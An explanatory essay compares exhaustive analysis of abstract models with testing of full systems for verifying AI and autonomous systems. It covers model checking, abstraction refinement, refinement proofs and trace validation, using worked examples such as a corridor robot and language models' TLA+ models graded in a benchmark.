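# Verifying AI: exhaustive analysis of an abstract model or testing of the full system

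## What each approach examines and what it can show

Verification is the process of determining whether a system meets a set of requirements. It is routine in chip design but harder for AI systems such as self-driving cars or robots that work among people. There are two broad approaches. Engineers can write a simplified mathematical description of the system, called an abstract model, and work out everything the model can do, or they can run the real system many times and watch what it does. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari et al., 2024) notes that direct mathematical proof may be impossible for many complex systems, which leaves engineers with testing or with a proof about a model.

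The engineer wanted to know everything the real system can do, and neither approach shows that. Exhaustive analysis covers all the behavior of an abstract model of the system, while testing covers only some of the behavior of the full system. Which limitation matters more depends on what one is trying to show.

### System, environment, specification

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) breaks the problem into three parts: the system S, its environment E, and the specification φ (phi), which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Verification means checking whether S, operating in E, satisfies φ. The answer is yes, sometimes with a proof, or no, usually with a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates φ.

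One of their examples is a self-driving car that has to keep a minimum distance from every other object while it moves. That φ is easy to write down and doesn't involve machine learning. Other specifications are much harder to write. Nobody has a precise definition of a pedestrian against which to check a camera system, for example, so Seshia and colleagues advise engineers to specify what the whole car must do and leave the object recogniser without an exact specification. E is even harder to specify. For a car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter, let alone describe how they change. Anyone who builds a model still has to fill in E, and anyone who tests the car has also chosen an E, written down or not, which consists of the roads, hours and weather in which the car happened to drive.

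φ applies to behaviours. A behaviour is one complete run of the system, the sequence of states it passes through for given inputs and surroundings. John Rushby, in *Tutorial Intro. to Modern Formal Methods*, a set of slides from the research institute SRI International, uses an example small enough to hold in one's head. Two programs share a resource that only one of them may use at a time. Each program is idle, trying to get in, or in, and each holds a ticket number, which is zero when it is idle. Those four facts together make up a state. A program that wants the resource takes a number one higher than the other's, and goes in once the other has no ticket or a higher one. The specification is that the two are never in at the same time.

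Rushby then deliberately breaks the design by deleting the "one higher", so that each program copies the other's number. A model checker, a tool that automatically examines every behaviour of a model, finds a counterexample in 0.02 seconds after visiting seven states. In it, the second program takes ticket number zero, which looks the same as having no ticket, and goes in. The first program does the same. Testing could also catch this, provided the two programs happened to take their steps in the right order during a test.

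### All behaviours of a small thing or some behaviours of a big one

Tests reach only a small part of what a system can do. In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), Edsger Dijkstra gave the example of a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. There are 2^54 possible pairs, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. A chip that does a billion multiplications a second would now finish in about seven months. But today's chips multiply 64-bit numbers, and trying all 2^128 pairs at the same speed would take about 10^22 years. A multiplier is also only one component and keeps no memory of earlier inputs, so a full system has far more cases to test.

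Testing a tiny sample of cases would be enough if the results carried over to the untested ones. In much of engineering they do; for example, a beam that holds ten tonnes will hold nine. Rushby argues in *Automated Formal Methods Enter the Mainstream* (2007) that software offers no such basis for extrapolation, because its behaviour comes from discrete choices and can change abruptly when a single input changes slightly. He was milder in *Model Checking and Other Ways of Automating Formal Methods* (1995), a position paper for a conference panel, where he accepted that engineers are fairly comfortable extrapolating for a simple sequential program once their tests have taken every branch both ways and run every loop zero times, once and many times. He thought that this comfort almost disappears when several components run at once and interact.

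Exhaustive analysis removes the need to extrapolate within the model. One method is to calculate with symbols, which Rushby illustrates with the identity x² − y² = (x − y)(x + y). Algebra proves it for all numbers, whereas calculating that 5·5 − 3·3 equals (5 − 3)(5 + 3) confirms it for only one pair. The other method is to check every case individually, which is feasible only for a small system, so the engineer usually has to analyze a smaller version of it.

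Rushby's example of shrinking is a sorting program. The real program takes any number of records of any size, so nobody can try all its inputs. Limit it to five records of two bits each, however, and the picture changes. Two bits allow four values, so the number of possible inputs is

4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 4^5 = 1,024,

and a computer can run all of them in no time. Rushby thinks that little may be lost this way. That is plausible, since a sorting program mostly cares about which record is bigger and not about how big the records are.

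A check on short lists can still miss errors, as Rushby's own example shows. Quicksort is a fast method that splits a list in two around a chosen value and then sorts the halves. Suppose the program uses quicksort for long lists but switches to a simpler method, inserting records one at a time, for lists of fewer than five. A check with four records would never run the quicksort code. A check with five would run one split and then leave the rest to the simpler method. Every input would pass, but the check would have tested almost none of the code that sorts real data. Rushby advises checking more than five records, which is feasible here because eight records of two bits make 65,536 inputs. But the engineer has to know about the switch to know that five is too few.

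A less obvious limitation of the same example is that no case has five different records, because there are only four possible values. A program that went wrong only when all five records differed would pass all 1,024 cases.

A downscaled model, made small by limiting sizes or numbers, can omit behaviours that matter. Sometimes an engineer can make sure the model allows everything the full system can do, so that a proof about the model also holds for the system. Rushby says that more often the inference from model to system is unsound. He recommends the method anyway, because a bug in the model probably indicates a bug in the system. He calls enumerating all the behaviours of a downscaled system "a much more potent debugging method" than exploring some of the behaviours of the original.

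Rushby repeats the claim in the later slides with a slightly different comparison, saying that exploring all behaviours of an approximate model finds more bugs, and more of the valuable ones, than exploring some behaviours of a more accurate model. He bases both versions on experience and gives no bug counts for either. The 1995 paper contains one relevant example, in which Rushby's group modelled several algorithms that let five processors agree on a sensor reading even when some of them are faulty. A tool enumerated every combination of faults in the class under study and rediscovered a bug that the group had earlier found, with much greater effort, while attempting a formal proof. This example favours enumeration over hand-guided theorem proving, but it doesn't compare enumeration with testing. Other researchers made that comparison by trying both approaches on the same software.

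Rushby also notes in his slides that both approaches depend on skill and luck. In testing, these affect whether the chosen test cases reveal a bug. Exhaustive analysis is certain to find a bug if the model, the environment and the properties are accurate enough for the bug to appear in them, but getting those right also takes skill and luck.

### Finding bugs and showing that none remain

The claim is about which approach finds more bugs. People easily mistake it for a claim about which approach better supports the conclusion that no bugs remain, but the two may not be the same approach.

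For the first question, a crude model does little harm, because what matters is how many real bugs it helps find. If the model produces a failure, the engineer tries it on the real system. If the real system fails the same way, the engineer has found a bug; if not, the engineer has lost a few hours. The second question depends on what it means when the check finds no failures. Rushby asks whether a model check that finds no bugs has verified the design or just used too crude a model or too weak a property. The sorting check with four records might catch many mistakes in the insertion code and still be worthless as evidence that the quicksort is right.

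Rushby advises engineers who aim at a full proof to run the design first, then explore a small model, and only then attempt the proof, so that they don't spend the effort of a proof on errors that easier methods would catch. An engineer who follows that advice will find few bugs at the proof stage, but that doesn't make the proof the weakest of the three pieces of evidence.

A system meets its specification only if all its behaviours do, so one violation is enough to show that it doesn't. A failed test on the real system is therefore conclusive, provided the specification and the test equipment are correct. A failure in a model is weaker evidence, because the model may allow behaviour that the system never produces, in which case the counterexample is spurious.

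A passing test shows that the system behaved acceptably in one case. Dijkstra wrote that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs "but never to show ...", and this holds for large systems. But as *Testing System Intelligence* (Sifakis, 2023) points out, testing from the outside can be exhaustive when the system has no memory and its set of possible inputs is finite. The sorting program with 1,024 possible inputs meets both conditions, so running them all proves something about that program, though not about the larger version. For other systems, passing tests can still support a useful claim about how often failures occur, provided the tests resemble actual use, but they can't show that failure is impossible.

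A proof does make a claim about every behaviour, but the claim depends on the proof's premises. Dijkstra proved the correctness of a short program that finds the remainder when one whole number, a, is divided by another. He then pointed out that the proof assumes a machine that does exact arithmetic on whole numbers from 0 to 2a. On a machine with a smaller range, the program can go wrong even though the proof contains no error, because the proof doesn't cover that machine.

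A recent case has the same structure on a larger scale. Ten AI agents wrote a file-compression library in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs, and proved that decompressing any compressed data under one gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes using another AI agent to fuzz the library, which means running it on huge numbers of deliberately mangled inputs. More than 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the library's own code, an impressive result for the proofs, but the fuzzing exposed two bugs in the surrounding code. The part that reads the headers of ZIP archives had no theorems about it, and a 156-byte file could make it request several exabytes of memory and crash. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program runs on and that every proof about such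 a program assumes is correct.

A proof also depends on the program that checks it. The release note that Lean (2026) published in July for version 4.32.2 describes a flaw in its kernel, the small core trusted to check proofs. A malicious program could use the flaw to get a proof of any statement accepted, even a false one. A separately written checker did not have the flaw, which is a good argument for using more than one. For someone verifying a car or a robot, the main worry is probably the three places where evidence from either approach can fail to support the claim, rather than flaws of this sort.

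### Three gaps

Exhaustive analysis of a model tells us about the real system only if the two match, and even a small mismatch can matter. The proof assistant Lean holds a logical definition of each function, which proofs use, and compiled code, which actually runs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a mismatch between the two in a function that extracts part of a string. Given an extremely large starting position, the definition returned an empty string and the compiled code returned the whole original. Lean lets a proof rely on compiled code if its writer accepts an extra assumption, and under that assumption the mismatch let the security firm "prove" that an empty string equals a non-empty one. Anything follows from a contradiction, and the firm used this one to derive Fermat's Last Theorem.

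The gap between a model and the real system is wider when the system is physical, and engineers can measure it. *Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Seshia, 2021) reports an experiment with a self-driving car turning right while a pedestrian crosses. The team ran 1,294 simulations, picked seven cases and repeated them with a real car on a test track. Cases that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track 93.5% of the time, but those that were unsafe in simulation were unsafe on the track only 62.5% of the time. The frequent false alarms waste effort, but the 6.5% of safe simulations that proved unsafe on the track are more worrying, because the simulator missed a real danger.

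With either approach, the specification may not match the intent, since a test also needs a rule for what counts as a pass. Rushby recalls that many early specifications for sorting required the output to be in order but not to contain the same records as the input. A program that ignores its input and always returns five zeros meets such a specification, so it would pass an exhaustive check and any number of tests. Rushby's remedy is to try to prove things that ought to follow from the specification, such as that sorting a list twice gives the same result as sorting it once. This cannot be proved from "the output is in order" alone, because the second pass might return a different ordered list, and the failed proof exposes the omission.

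The last gap is between the tests and actual use. Sifakis argues that ten billion miles driven in simulation are little evidence that an autonomous driving system is safe enough until somebody relates them to real miles and shows that they cover the different roads, traffic and weather in proportion to their importance. Testing in actual use would close the gap, but Leahy and colleagues point out that collecting enough real-world data means putting an unverified system on the road for a long time when the requirement is, for example, fewer than one accident per million hours of motorway driving in daylight. The conditions of use also change, because owners deploy systems in places the designers did not have in mind, surroundings change over the years, and an autonomous system can itself change the surroundings it works in.

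## Building an abstract model and exploring all its behaviours

Exhaustive analysis needs a model that a computer can search completely. A robot in a corridor is an example small enough to follow by hand. The corridor has 1,000 cells, numbered 0 to 999. The robot starts in cell 0 and at each step moves two cells forward or two cells back, never past either end. Cell 501 is an open shaft, and the specification is that the robot never enters it. The robot meets this specification because it starts on an even cell and every move takes it to another even cell. Since the right answer is obvious, a method's mistakes are easy to see.

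### States, transitions and reachability

A transition system consists of a set S of states, a set I of initial states, and a transition relation R, which contains the pair (s, t) whenever the system can go from s to t in one step. *Model Checking and Abstraction* (Clarke, Grumberg and Long, 1994) uses this definition for programs, where a state lists the current value of every variable. For the robot, S is the 1,000 cells, I contains only cell 0, and R contains (0, 2), (2, 0), (2, 4) and so on. R also contains (499, 501), because a robot in cell 499 could move to 501, whether or not it can ever reach 499.

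A state is reachable if some sequence of transitions leads to it from an initial state. To find out whether a bad state is reachable, a program can do the following:

1. Put every initial state on a to-do list and in a table of states already seen.
2. Take a state off the list. If it is bad, stop and report the path that led to it.
3. Otherwise, work out every state that one transition leads to. Add each one that is not yet in the table to both the table and the list, with a note of where it came from.
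4. Go back to step 2. Once the list is empty, no bad state is reachable.

For the robot, the program visits the 500 even cells and stops. The robot has infinitely many behaviours, since it can wander back and forth for ever, but they all pass through the same 500 states, and the table keeps the program from exploring any state twice. Holzmann explains in *Software Model Checking*, a set of lecture notes from Bell Laboratories, that the table makes the work of the search grow in proportion to the number of states instead of exponentially.

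Some specifications are violated by a loop of states rather than by any single state. For example, a traffic light must keep turning red however long it runs, and it fails if it can enter a loop and repeat it for ever without turning red. Engineers write such requirements in temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always" and "eventually", and the tool looks for a reachable loop on which the requirement fails. *Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009), the lecture the method's inventors gave as winners of the Turing Award, reports that for one widely used temporal logic the checking time grows only linearly with the size of the model and the length of the formula, but the difficulty is that the model can be very large.

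### State explosion

A system of n components with k states each can have k^n states. Two robots in the corridor have 1,000^2, or a million, joint states, and ten robots have 10^30. The number of states also grows exponentially with data, since a counter with n bits has 2^n states. In 2009, Clarke and colleagues thought that listing states one by one might be adequate for about a million states, which is enough for two robots. Computers have improved since then, but every extra robot multiplies the number of states by a thousand.

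Even a simple device can have millions of states. *Software Model Checking Takes Off* (Miller, Whalen and Cofer, 2010) describes the control logic of a microwave oven with three modes, three on-off inputs (the start button, the clear button and the door) and two numbers from 0 to 639 for the cooking time. That makes 3 × 2^3 × 640^2, or about 9.8 million states, and the total is this large mainly because of the two numbers. A model checker found in only a few seconds that the oven could keep cooking with the door open, because the rule that counts down the time took priority over the rule that stops the cooking.

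How an engineer writes the model can matter more than the speed of the computer. Holzmann compares two models of a server with three users, each with up to five waiting requests. A single queue with fifteen places has 21,523,360 possible states, because it records the order in which requests from different users arrived. Three separate queues with five places each have 6^3 = 216. If the order between users doesn't matter to the specification, the smaller model is sufficient.

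Engineers can also keep the model and change how the computer stores it. Symbolic model checking replaces the table of states with a formula that describes the whole set. The robot's reachable cells, for example, are "the even numbers below 1,000", and in binary a number is even if its last bit is 0. The formula is usually stored as a binary decision diagram, a graph that tests one bit at a time and stores repeated parts only once. The tool starts with a formula for the initial states, computes one for the states reachable in at most one step, then in at most two, and stops when a round adds nothing new. Ten robots have about 10^27 reachable joint states, but the formula only needs to repeat the condition "even and below 1,000" for each robot's position. *Symbolic Model Checking* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1992) describes using this technique to check models with more than 10^20 states,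 when published methods that listed states could handle at most 10^8.

The saving depends on regularity in the set of states. The size of a diagram can change greatly with the order in which it tests the bits, and diagrams for multiplication grow exponentially with the length of the numbers. Burch and colleagues accept that the method does not always prevent a state explosion.

Another technique, partial-order reduction, works because the order of events often makes no difference. In Holzmann's example, two programs run at the same time, with every variable starting at zero. The first sets x to 1 and then adds 2 to a shared number g. The second sets y to 1 and then doubles g. The four actions can occur in six orders, but the result depends only on whether the addition comes before the doubling, which leaves g at 4, or after it, which leaves g at 2. The tool therefore needs to explore only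 two orders. Two programs of ten steps each would have 184,756 possible orders, so the potential reduction is large. In the best cases it grows exponentially with the number of programs. There is no reduction if every action affects every other, or in circuits whose parts all move in step.

Partial-order reduction can also give a wrong answer if the tool ignores the specification. Suppose the specification is that x is never smaller than y. The order of "set x to 1" and "set y to 1" matters, because a run that sets y first violates the specification for a moment. Both runs that Holzmann keeps set x first, so checking only those two would miss the violation. The tool has to treat the two actions as dependent, which leaves four groups of orders to explore instead of two.

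Holzmann's group built a model of an experimental telephone switch in 1980. Checking it fully would have taken seven days with the computers and algorithms of the time, but by about 2000 it took seven seconds. Computers that double in speed every 18 months become roughly 10,000 times faster over twenty years, so better algorithms account for the remaining factor of about eight. The limits of the machines had made the full check infeasible in 1980, and better algorithms also reduced the memory it needed.

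### Models that allow more than the system does

None of these techniques copes with ten thousand variables full of arbitrary data. For that, an engineer has to discard detail, preferably in a way that keeps the proof valid for the real system. The standard way is to choose an abstraction function h, which assigns every state s of the real system to an abstract state h(s). Many real states share one abstract state. The abstract system then follows from three rules:

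- An abstract state a is initial if some initial state s has h(s) = a.
- There is a transition from a to b if the real system has a transition from some s to some t with h(s) = a and h(t) = b.
- An abstract state a is bad if some bad state s has h(s) = a.

The result is an over-approximation, a model that allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. If no bad state is reachable in the abstract system, none is reachable in the real one. The proof is by contraposition. If the real system can reach a bad state, then some path s0, s1, …, sn starts in an initial state, follows real transitions and ends in a bad state. By the first rule, h(s0) is initial; by the second, each step from h(si) to h(si+1) is an abstract transition; and by the third, h(sn) is bad. So the abstract system can reach a bad state too.

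The proof needs the abstract system to have at least these initial states and transitions, and it still works if there are more. Without this allowance, an engineer would have to list every real transition to apply the second rule, and would face the same explosion that the abstraction was supposed to avoid. Clarke and colleagues showed in their 1994 paper how a tool can build an abstract system with a few extra initial states and transitions directly from the text of a program, without constructing the full system. One of the circuits they checked had more than 10^1300 reachable states.

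They checked a 16-bit multiplier using an h that kept only the remainders of one factor and of the result after division by a small number m. This works because the remainder of a product depends only on the remainders of its factors. They ran the check for m = 5, 7, 9, 11 and 32. No two of these numbers share a divisor greater than 1, and their product is 110,880, so a 16-bit result, which is always below 65,536, must be exactly right if all five remainders are right. The check took just under half an hour on a workstation of the time, for a circuit that was too complex to check directly. But the specification let the circuit report an overflow instead of giving a result, so a circuit that always reported an overflow would have passed. They ruled this out with another check, in which h kept only the rough size of each number.

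The theorem covers claims about what every behaviour does, but not claims that some behaviour exists, because the abstraction may have added that behaviour. Deadlock is a common case. If h merges a state in which the system is stuck with one from which it can move, the resulting abstract state can move, so the abstract model doesn't show the deadlock. Clarke and colleagues advise proving the stronger claim that the system makes progress. In a footnote, one of them, who "prefers systems that will do something useful to those that might", argues that engineers should want this anyway.

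### Spurious counterexamples and how to remove them

The obvious abstraction h for the corridor has three values: "before" for cells 0 to 500, "at" for cell 501 and "after" for cells 502 to 999. The robot starts in "before", and the pair (499, 501) creates a transition from "before" to "at". The abstract robot can therefore fall into the shaft on its first step, so the check fails even though the real robot is safe.

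The converse of the theorem is therefore false. An abstract path can combine transitions from different real states, here a start in cell 0 and a move from cell 499, even if no real behaviour contains both. If cell 501 held a charging point instead of a shaft, the same model would wrongly imply that the robot can recharge.

An engineer could look at the false alarm, see the problem and choose a better h. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, automated this in 2000 with a loop of four steps:

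1. Abstract. The tool chooses a first h from the comparisons that appear in the program, such as "is the position less than 501?".
2. Check. It searches the abstract system. If no bad state is reachable, the real system is safe and the loop ends.
3. Replay. If there is an abstract counterexample, the tool follows it in the real system. It takes the initial states that belong to the first abstract state on the path, works out which real states in the second abstract state they lead to, and continues in this way. If some real state survives to the end, the counterexample is real and the tool reports it. If the set becomes empty on the way, the counterexample is spurious.
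4. Refine. The tool finds the last abstract state that the replay reached and splits it, so that the real states the replay arrived in are separate from those that have the transition onwards. Then it returns to the check.

In the corridor, the replay starts with the set {0}. One step leads to cell 2, not cell 501, so the set becomes empty and the counterexample is spurious. The refinement has to put cell 0, where the replay was, and cell 499, where the transition to the shaft starts, into different abstract states.

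One way to do so is to add "even or odd" to the description of every cell. This gives five abstract states: "before, even", "before, odd", "at", "after, even" and "after, odd". The robot starts in "before, even". It can stay there or cross to "after, even", where it can stay or cross back. The only transitions into "at" come from the two odd states, which the robot never reaches. The check proves the robot safe by visiting two abstract states, and it would be no harder for a corridor with a billion cells.

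But many other splits also separate cell 0 from cell 499. Ideally the tool would choose the one that adds the fewest abstract states, but Clarke and colleagues proved that finding it is NP-hard, so no known method finds it quickly in every case. Their tool uses a shortcut that splits off just the states the replay reached. On the corridor, with position as the only variable, the first round would split off cell 0. The next counterexample would go from cell 0 to the rest of "before" and then to the shaft. The replay would get as far as cell 2, so the second round would split off cell 2. If the checker always returned the shortest counterexample, the tool would need 500 rounds to prove the robot safe, and its final model would have 503 states, three more than the robot can reach.

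The refinement loop always ends when the real system is finite and the counterexamples are paths or loops, because each round splits an abstract state, and an abstract state containing only one real state can't be split. This guarantee helps little if the loop ends only after separating every state that matters, as the corridor example shows. The method can work better on real designs. The team tried it on a Fujitsu multimedia processor that two other model checkers had failed to verify. The tool abstracted 144 of about 350 variables, refined the model three times and found a previously unknown bug. But Fujitsu's engineers had first cut the design by hand from about 61,500 lines of code to about 10,600. The theorem connects the abstract model to this shorter version, so whether the other 51,000 lines could affect the result depends on how well the engineers made their cuts.

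### A slip that the model leaves out

Suppose the real robot has a worn wheel, and about once in a million steps it moves one cell instead of two. After a single slip it is on an odd cell, and ordinary steps can then take it into the shaft. The proof still holds for a robot that always moves two cells, but the real robot is unsafe.

Testing would probably miss this as well. The chance that at least one slip occurs during a test of 10,000 steps is

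1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.00995,

or about 1%. Even a test with a slip in it might end before the robot got anywhere near the shaft, so the testers would have to notice the slip itself and understand what it meant.

If the engineer adds the slip to the model, however, the search finds the danger. The robot takes 250 ordinary steps to cell 500 and then slips into 501. The search ignores probability, so it treats an event that happens once in a million steps like any other transition. This makes exhaustive analysis very good at finding rare failures, as long as somebody thought of the failure, or measured the wheel, when building the model. But while the search shows that the robot can fall, it doesn't show how often it will.

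Holzmann recommends modelling the surroundings in a way that makes such omissions less likely. His example is a program that reads files from a remote server over an optical fibre. A faithful model of the fibre, with its clusters of errors, could take thousands of states. He would replace it with a single state that can lose, duplicate, insert or distort any message at any time, or disconnect. The server also becomes a single state, which accepts or rejects requests at random. If the program works correctly with these, it works with any fibre and server that do nothing worse, so the cruder model gives a stronger result. For the robot, the equivalent is a model in which any step can slip. That model correctly rules out a proof of safety, so the engineer has to change the robot, perhaps by adding a sensor that stops it in front of the shaft. Comparing a model with the system can reveal errors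 in the model, but less of this is needed when the model allows more behaviour than the real surroundings do.

### Choosing a model and a method

An over-approximation is the right choice when the aim is to show that something never happens. Its drawbacks are spurious counterexamples and the work of finding an h that removes them. A downscaled model is much easier to make, often by changing one constant. But no general theorem extends its results to the real system, because the real system may have transitions with no counterpart in the small one.

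A change to the corridor shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that a robot in cell 998 that tries to go forward rolls until it hits the end wall and stops in cell 999. It is then on an odd cell, and 249 steps back take it into the shaft. An engineer who shrinks the corridor to 101 cells, numbered 0 to 100, and moves the shaft to cell 51 will miss this bug, because the last cell is even and the robot never leaves the even cells. The same check with 100 cells would have found it. The five-state abstraction always exposes the bug, because the move from 998 to 999 forces a transition from "after, even" to "after, odd", and the proof of safety fails.

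Clarke and colleagues point out that for many families of systems, such as a protocol that should work for any number of participants, checking a small model of one fixed size is enough. Someone has to prove this for each family, though. No single length would be enough for the corridor with the wall, because whether the robot is safe depends on whether the number of cells is even or odd.

Some models are useful even though they come with no guarantee. Miller and colleagues wanted to check the part of a drone's flight software that calculates the commands for its six control surfaces. This part uses floating-point numbers, the computer's format for decimals, which their tool could not handle. They converted these to whole numbers and lost precision, so finding no errors would have proved nothing about the original model. But they could easily check whether any error they found was also in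 the original, and they called the exercise "a highly effective debugging step".

The other choice is between searching a finite model and proving a theorem about the system. For the corridor, the proof is short. Cell 0 is even, adding or subtracting 2 keeps an even number even, and 501 is odd, so the robot never reaches it. This proof holds for a corridor of any length, including an infinite one, which no enumeration could cover. But someone has to notice that the robot's cell number is always even. The specification itself, "the robot is not in cell 501", cannot support such a proof, because a robot in cell 499 satisfies it and can violate it one step later. The same pair, (499, 501), caused the error in the abstract model. Miller and colleagues met this problem with newer tools that use induction to handle real numbers and infinitely many states. The tools can handle more systems, but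 the engineer has to phrase each property so that the induction works.

Finite search needs no such insight, and it produces a counterexample when the property being checked doesn't hold. A failed proof attempt may mean that the system is wrong or only that nobody has found the right argument. Clarke and colleagues consider this difference a major reason industry adopted model checking sooner than proof, since most programs contain errors. They also describe hand-written proofs as tedious and too hard to construct for large programs. That objection is weaker now that AI agents can write the proofs, as they did for the compression library in Lean.

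Finite search works best on logic made up of on-off values and short lists of options. Miller and colleagues used it on the software that controls which information appears on each screen in an airliner's cockpit. They split the software into five components, the largest with 1.5 × 10^37 reachable states, checked 563 properties and found 98 errors in early versions. For systems too big to search in one go, they suggest searching the parts and using a theorem prover to combine the results. This seems the most sensible approach, since the search automates the tedious work and the proof extends the results to the whole system.

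Some tools search the real program instead of a model. Godefroid describes them in *Between Testing and Verification*. They run the program under a scheduler that chooses which process moves next and tries the possible orders one by one. This avoids errors in a hand-written model of the program, although the engineer often still has to supply a simplified environment. A single state of a large program can take up megabytes, so some of these tools don't store visited states and explore every run only up to a fixed length. Godefroid reports that exploring all runs of up to about 50 messages is often enough to exercise a communication protocol thoroughly, whereas runs of 50 shared-memory reads and writes typically cover only a tiny fraction of a program's behaviour. For the robot that rolls into the wall, a search of every run of up to 50 steps would get no further than cell 100, and the shortest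 run that ends in the shaft takes 749 steps.

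## Checking the model against the system and the specification against the intent

Searching the program itself avoids the question of whether a model matches it, but often can't go deep enough. Most exhaustive analyses therefore use a separate model, and somebody has to show that the program does only what the model allows. A proof is the strongest way to show this. Without one, a tool can translate the program into a model by fixed rules, or engineers can compare the model with recordings of the program running, or run both on random inputs and check whether the outputs agree.

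### Refinement proofs

A program refines a model if every behaviour of the program corresponds to a behaviour that the model allows. To prove this, an engineer chooses a function r that assigns each state of the program to a state of the model, and shows that three conditions hold for all the states the program can reach:

- If s is an initial state of the program, r(s) is an initial state of the model.
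- If the program can go from s to t in one step, either the model can go from r(s) to r(t) in one step, or r(s) and r(t) are the same state.
- If s violates the specification, so does r(s).

If the conditions hold and the model is safe, the program is safe too, for the same reason as with the abstraction h. The conditions held automatically for h because the tool derived the abstract model from the system. Here somebody has written the model separately and has to prove that the conditions hold for the actual code.

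Such a proof can reveal a mismatch between the corridor robot and its model. In the model, the robot goes from cell 500 to cell 502 in a single step. Suppose the motor software actually moves it one cell, reads a sensor, and then moves it another. The robot is then briefly in cell 501, which is the shaft. By the third condition, r must map this state to the model's cell 501, but the model can't reach that cell from cell 0, so no choice of r works. The proof fails, as it should, because the real robot would fall in. The earlier safety proof was valid, but only for a robot that moves from cell 500 to cell 502 without entering cell 501.

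Proofs about real code also need descriptions of everything the code depends on. Amazon's cloud division verified its Nitro Isolation Engine, which isolates virtual machines that share a server. According to *Isabelle/HOL*, an article on the proof assistant Amazon used, much of the quarter of a million lines of proof consists of specifications, which describe the processor, the code, what each function should do and the security properties. The proof can't establish that the physical chip matches its description, or that these security properties are the ones customers need.

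### Mechanical translation

A tool can also derive the model from the code. It needs a semantics for the programming language, a set of rules that give every construct a mathematical meaning. A theorem about the model is then a theorem about the program, provided the rules are right and the tool follows them. Engineers usually trust the tool without a proof that it does.

People may also have to help the translator. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* describes an attempt to translate part of Linux into Lean. The translator could not handle a union, a piece of memory that a program can read as several different types, so it produced no output for the code that parses messages. The team replaced the union with an array of 40 bytes and wrote functions that read it at fixed positions. They added automatic checks that every position and size matches the real memory layout, but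 a person still made a modelling decision in a step that was supposed to be mechanical.

Announcements of verified software don't always make such decisions easy to find, so it is worth comparing the announcements with the proof files. The Ethereum Foundation did this for SP1, a virtual machine that runs programs written for RISC-V, an open processor design. The announcement listed some ordinary assumptions, such as the correctness of Lean's kernel and of the developers' own translation of the official RISC-V specification. It also listed some less ordinary ones, including the correctness of the mechanism that joins statements proved about different components. The reviewers then searched the code for axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Finding them is easy because Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, but judging whether they are true is harder.

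### Comparing a model with recorded runs

Trace validation checks a model against a running program without requiring a proof about the code. Engineers add logging to the program, run it, and use a model checker to test whether the model could have produced the recorded sequence of states. A mismatch usually means that the model is wrong.

Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SYSMOBENCH*, used this method to grade models written by AI. Their benchmark contains eleven systems, from a 175-line queue to ZooKeeper's 5,360 lines of code for electing a leader among a group of servers. The AI has to write a model of each system in TLA+, a notation that Amazon, Microsoft and others use for this purpose. The grading has four phases:

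1. Syntax: whether the model is valid TLA+.
2. Runtime: how much of the model a model checker can execute without errors.
3. Conformance: the share of logged actions in the real code that appeared in the recordings and that the model reproduced without a mismatch.
4. Invariants: whether the model has the properties that the system should have, such as never letting two threads hold the same lock.

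The team reran the benchmark in 2026 with newer language models and described the results in an article for SIGOPS, a professional association for operating-systems researchers. Scores for syntax were close to 100%, but even the leading language models averaged only about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants. The team had suspected something like this since asking Claude for a model of Etcd, a database that uses the Raft algorithm to keep its copies consistent. Claude's answer looked polished and ran without errors, but it modeled the algorithm in the Raft paper and reflected little of Etcd itself.

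Each ZooKeeper server keeps a table of election votes with one entry per sender, so a new vote from a server overwrites its old one. Claude Sonnet's model of ZooKeeper instead added each new vote to a set and kept the old ones. Suppose there are three servers, two votes are a majority, and server B first votes for itself and then switches to C. The real table now has only B's vote for C, while the model has both of B's votes. If one other server votes for B, the model can find a majority for B even though B has only that one vote left. A model checker might then report an election bug that ZooKeeper doesn't have.

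The same model also contained the opposite error. When a real server gets a message from a later round of the election, it moves its own round counter forward and then processes the message. The model combined the two steps into one condition, that the message's round must not be later than the server's own, so it ignored these messages, which occur in every election. For proving safety, this is the worse of the two errors, because a missing behaviour can let a check pass when the real system would fail.

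Trace validation is good at finding behaviours the model is missing but can be poor at finding extra ones the model allows. A model that allows anything would match every recording. The check caught the extra vote only because the model's step had to keep the old vote and so could not produce the table that the server recorded. The invariant phase makes up for much of this weakness, since a model that allows anything violates every safety property.

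The low scores are for language models writing a TLA+ model on their own, and may be a poor guide to what AI agents can do. The same team is developing Specula, an agent specialised in this work, and reports that it gets full marks for both conformance and invariants on the current tasks. The team also found that general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex were already strong at this work. Because the team makes both Specula and the benchmark, results on systems from outside the benchmark would be more convincing.

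Even a perfect score would cover only the code that ran during logging. The benchmark splits each recording into single steps, each with the state before, the action and the state after, and checks each one separately. For a lock in the operating system Asterinas, one kind of request had no steps to check because the program never made that request during the recording. The tool reported the gap but couldn't fill it. The comparison also leaves out some detail. The models often reduce a server's log to its length and the round number of its last entry, so they can't reproduce an action that reads an entry in the middle, and the team loosens those checks by hand.

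### Learning a model from the system

If engineers have neither the source code nor useful logs, they can still run the model and the program on the same random inputs and compare the outputs. This is the weakest of the four checks. The outputs can agree while the internal states differ, and the difference may show only after a later input. Random testing is also unlikely to try a particular sequence of inputs, since 200 possible inputs give eight million sequences of three.

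A cleverer approach is to use the system's answers to build the model in the first place. Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis proposed this in 1999 under the name black-box checking. It works as follows:

1. The tool sends sequences of inputs to the system, records the outputs and builds a small state machine that reproduces them.
2. A model checker compares this machine with the specification.
3. If it finds a counterexample, the tool tries it on the real system. If the system fails too, the bug is real. If not, the tool corrects the model and goes back to step 2.
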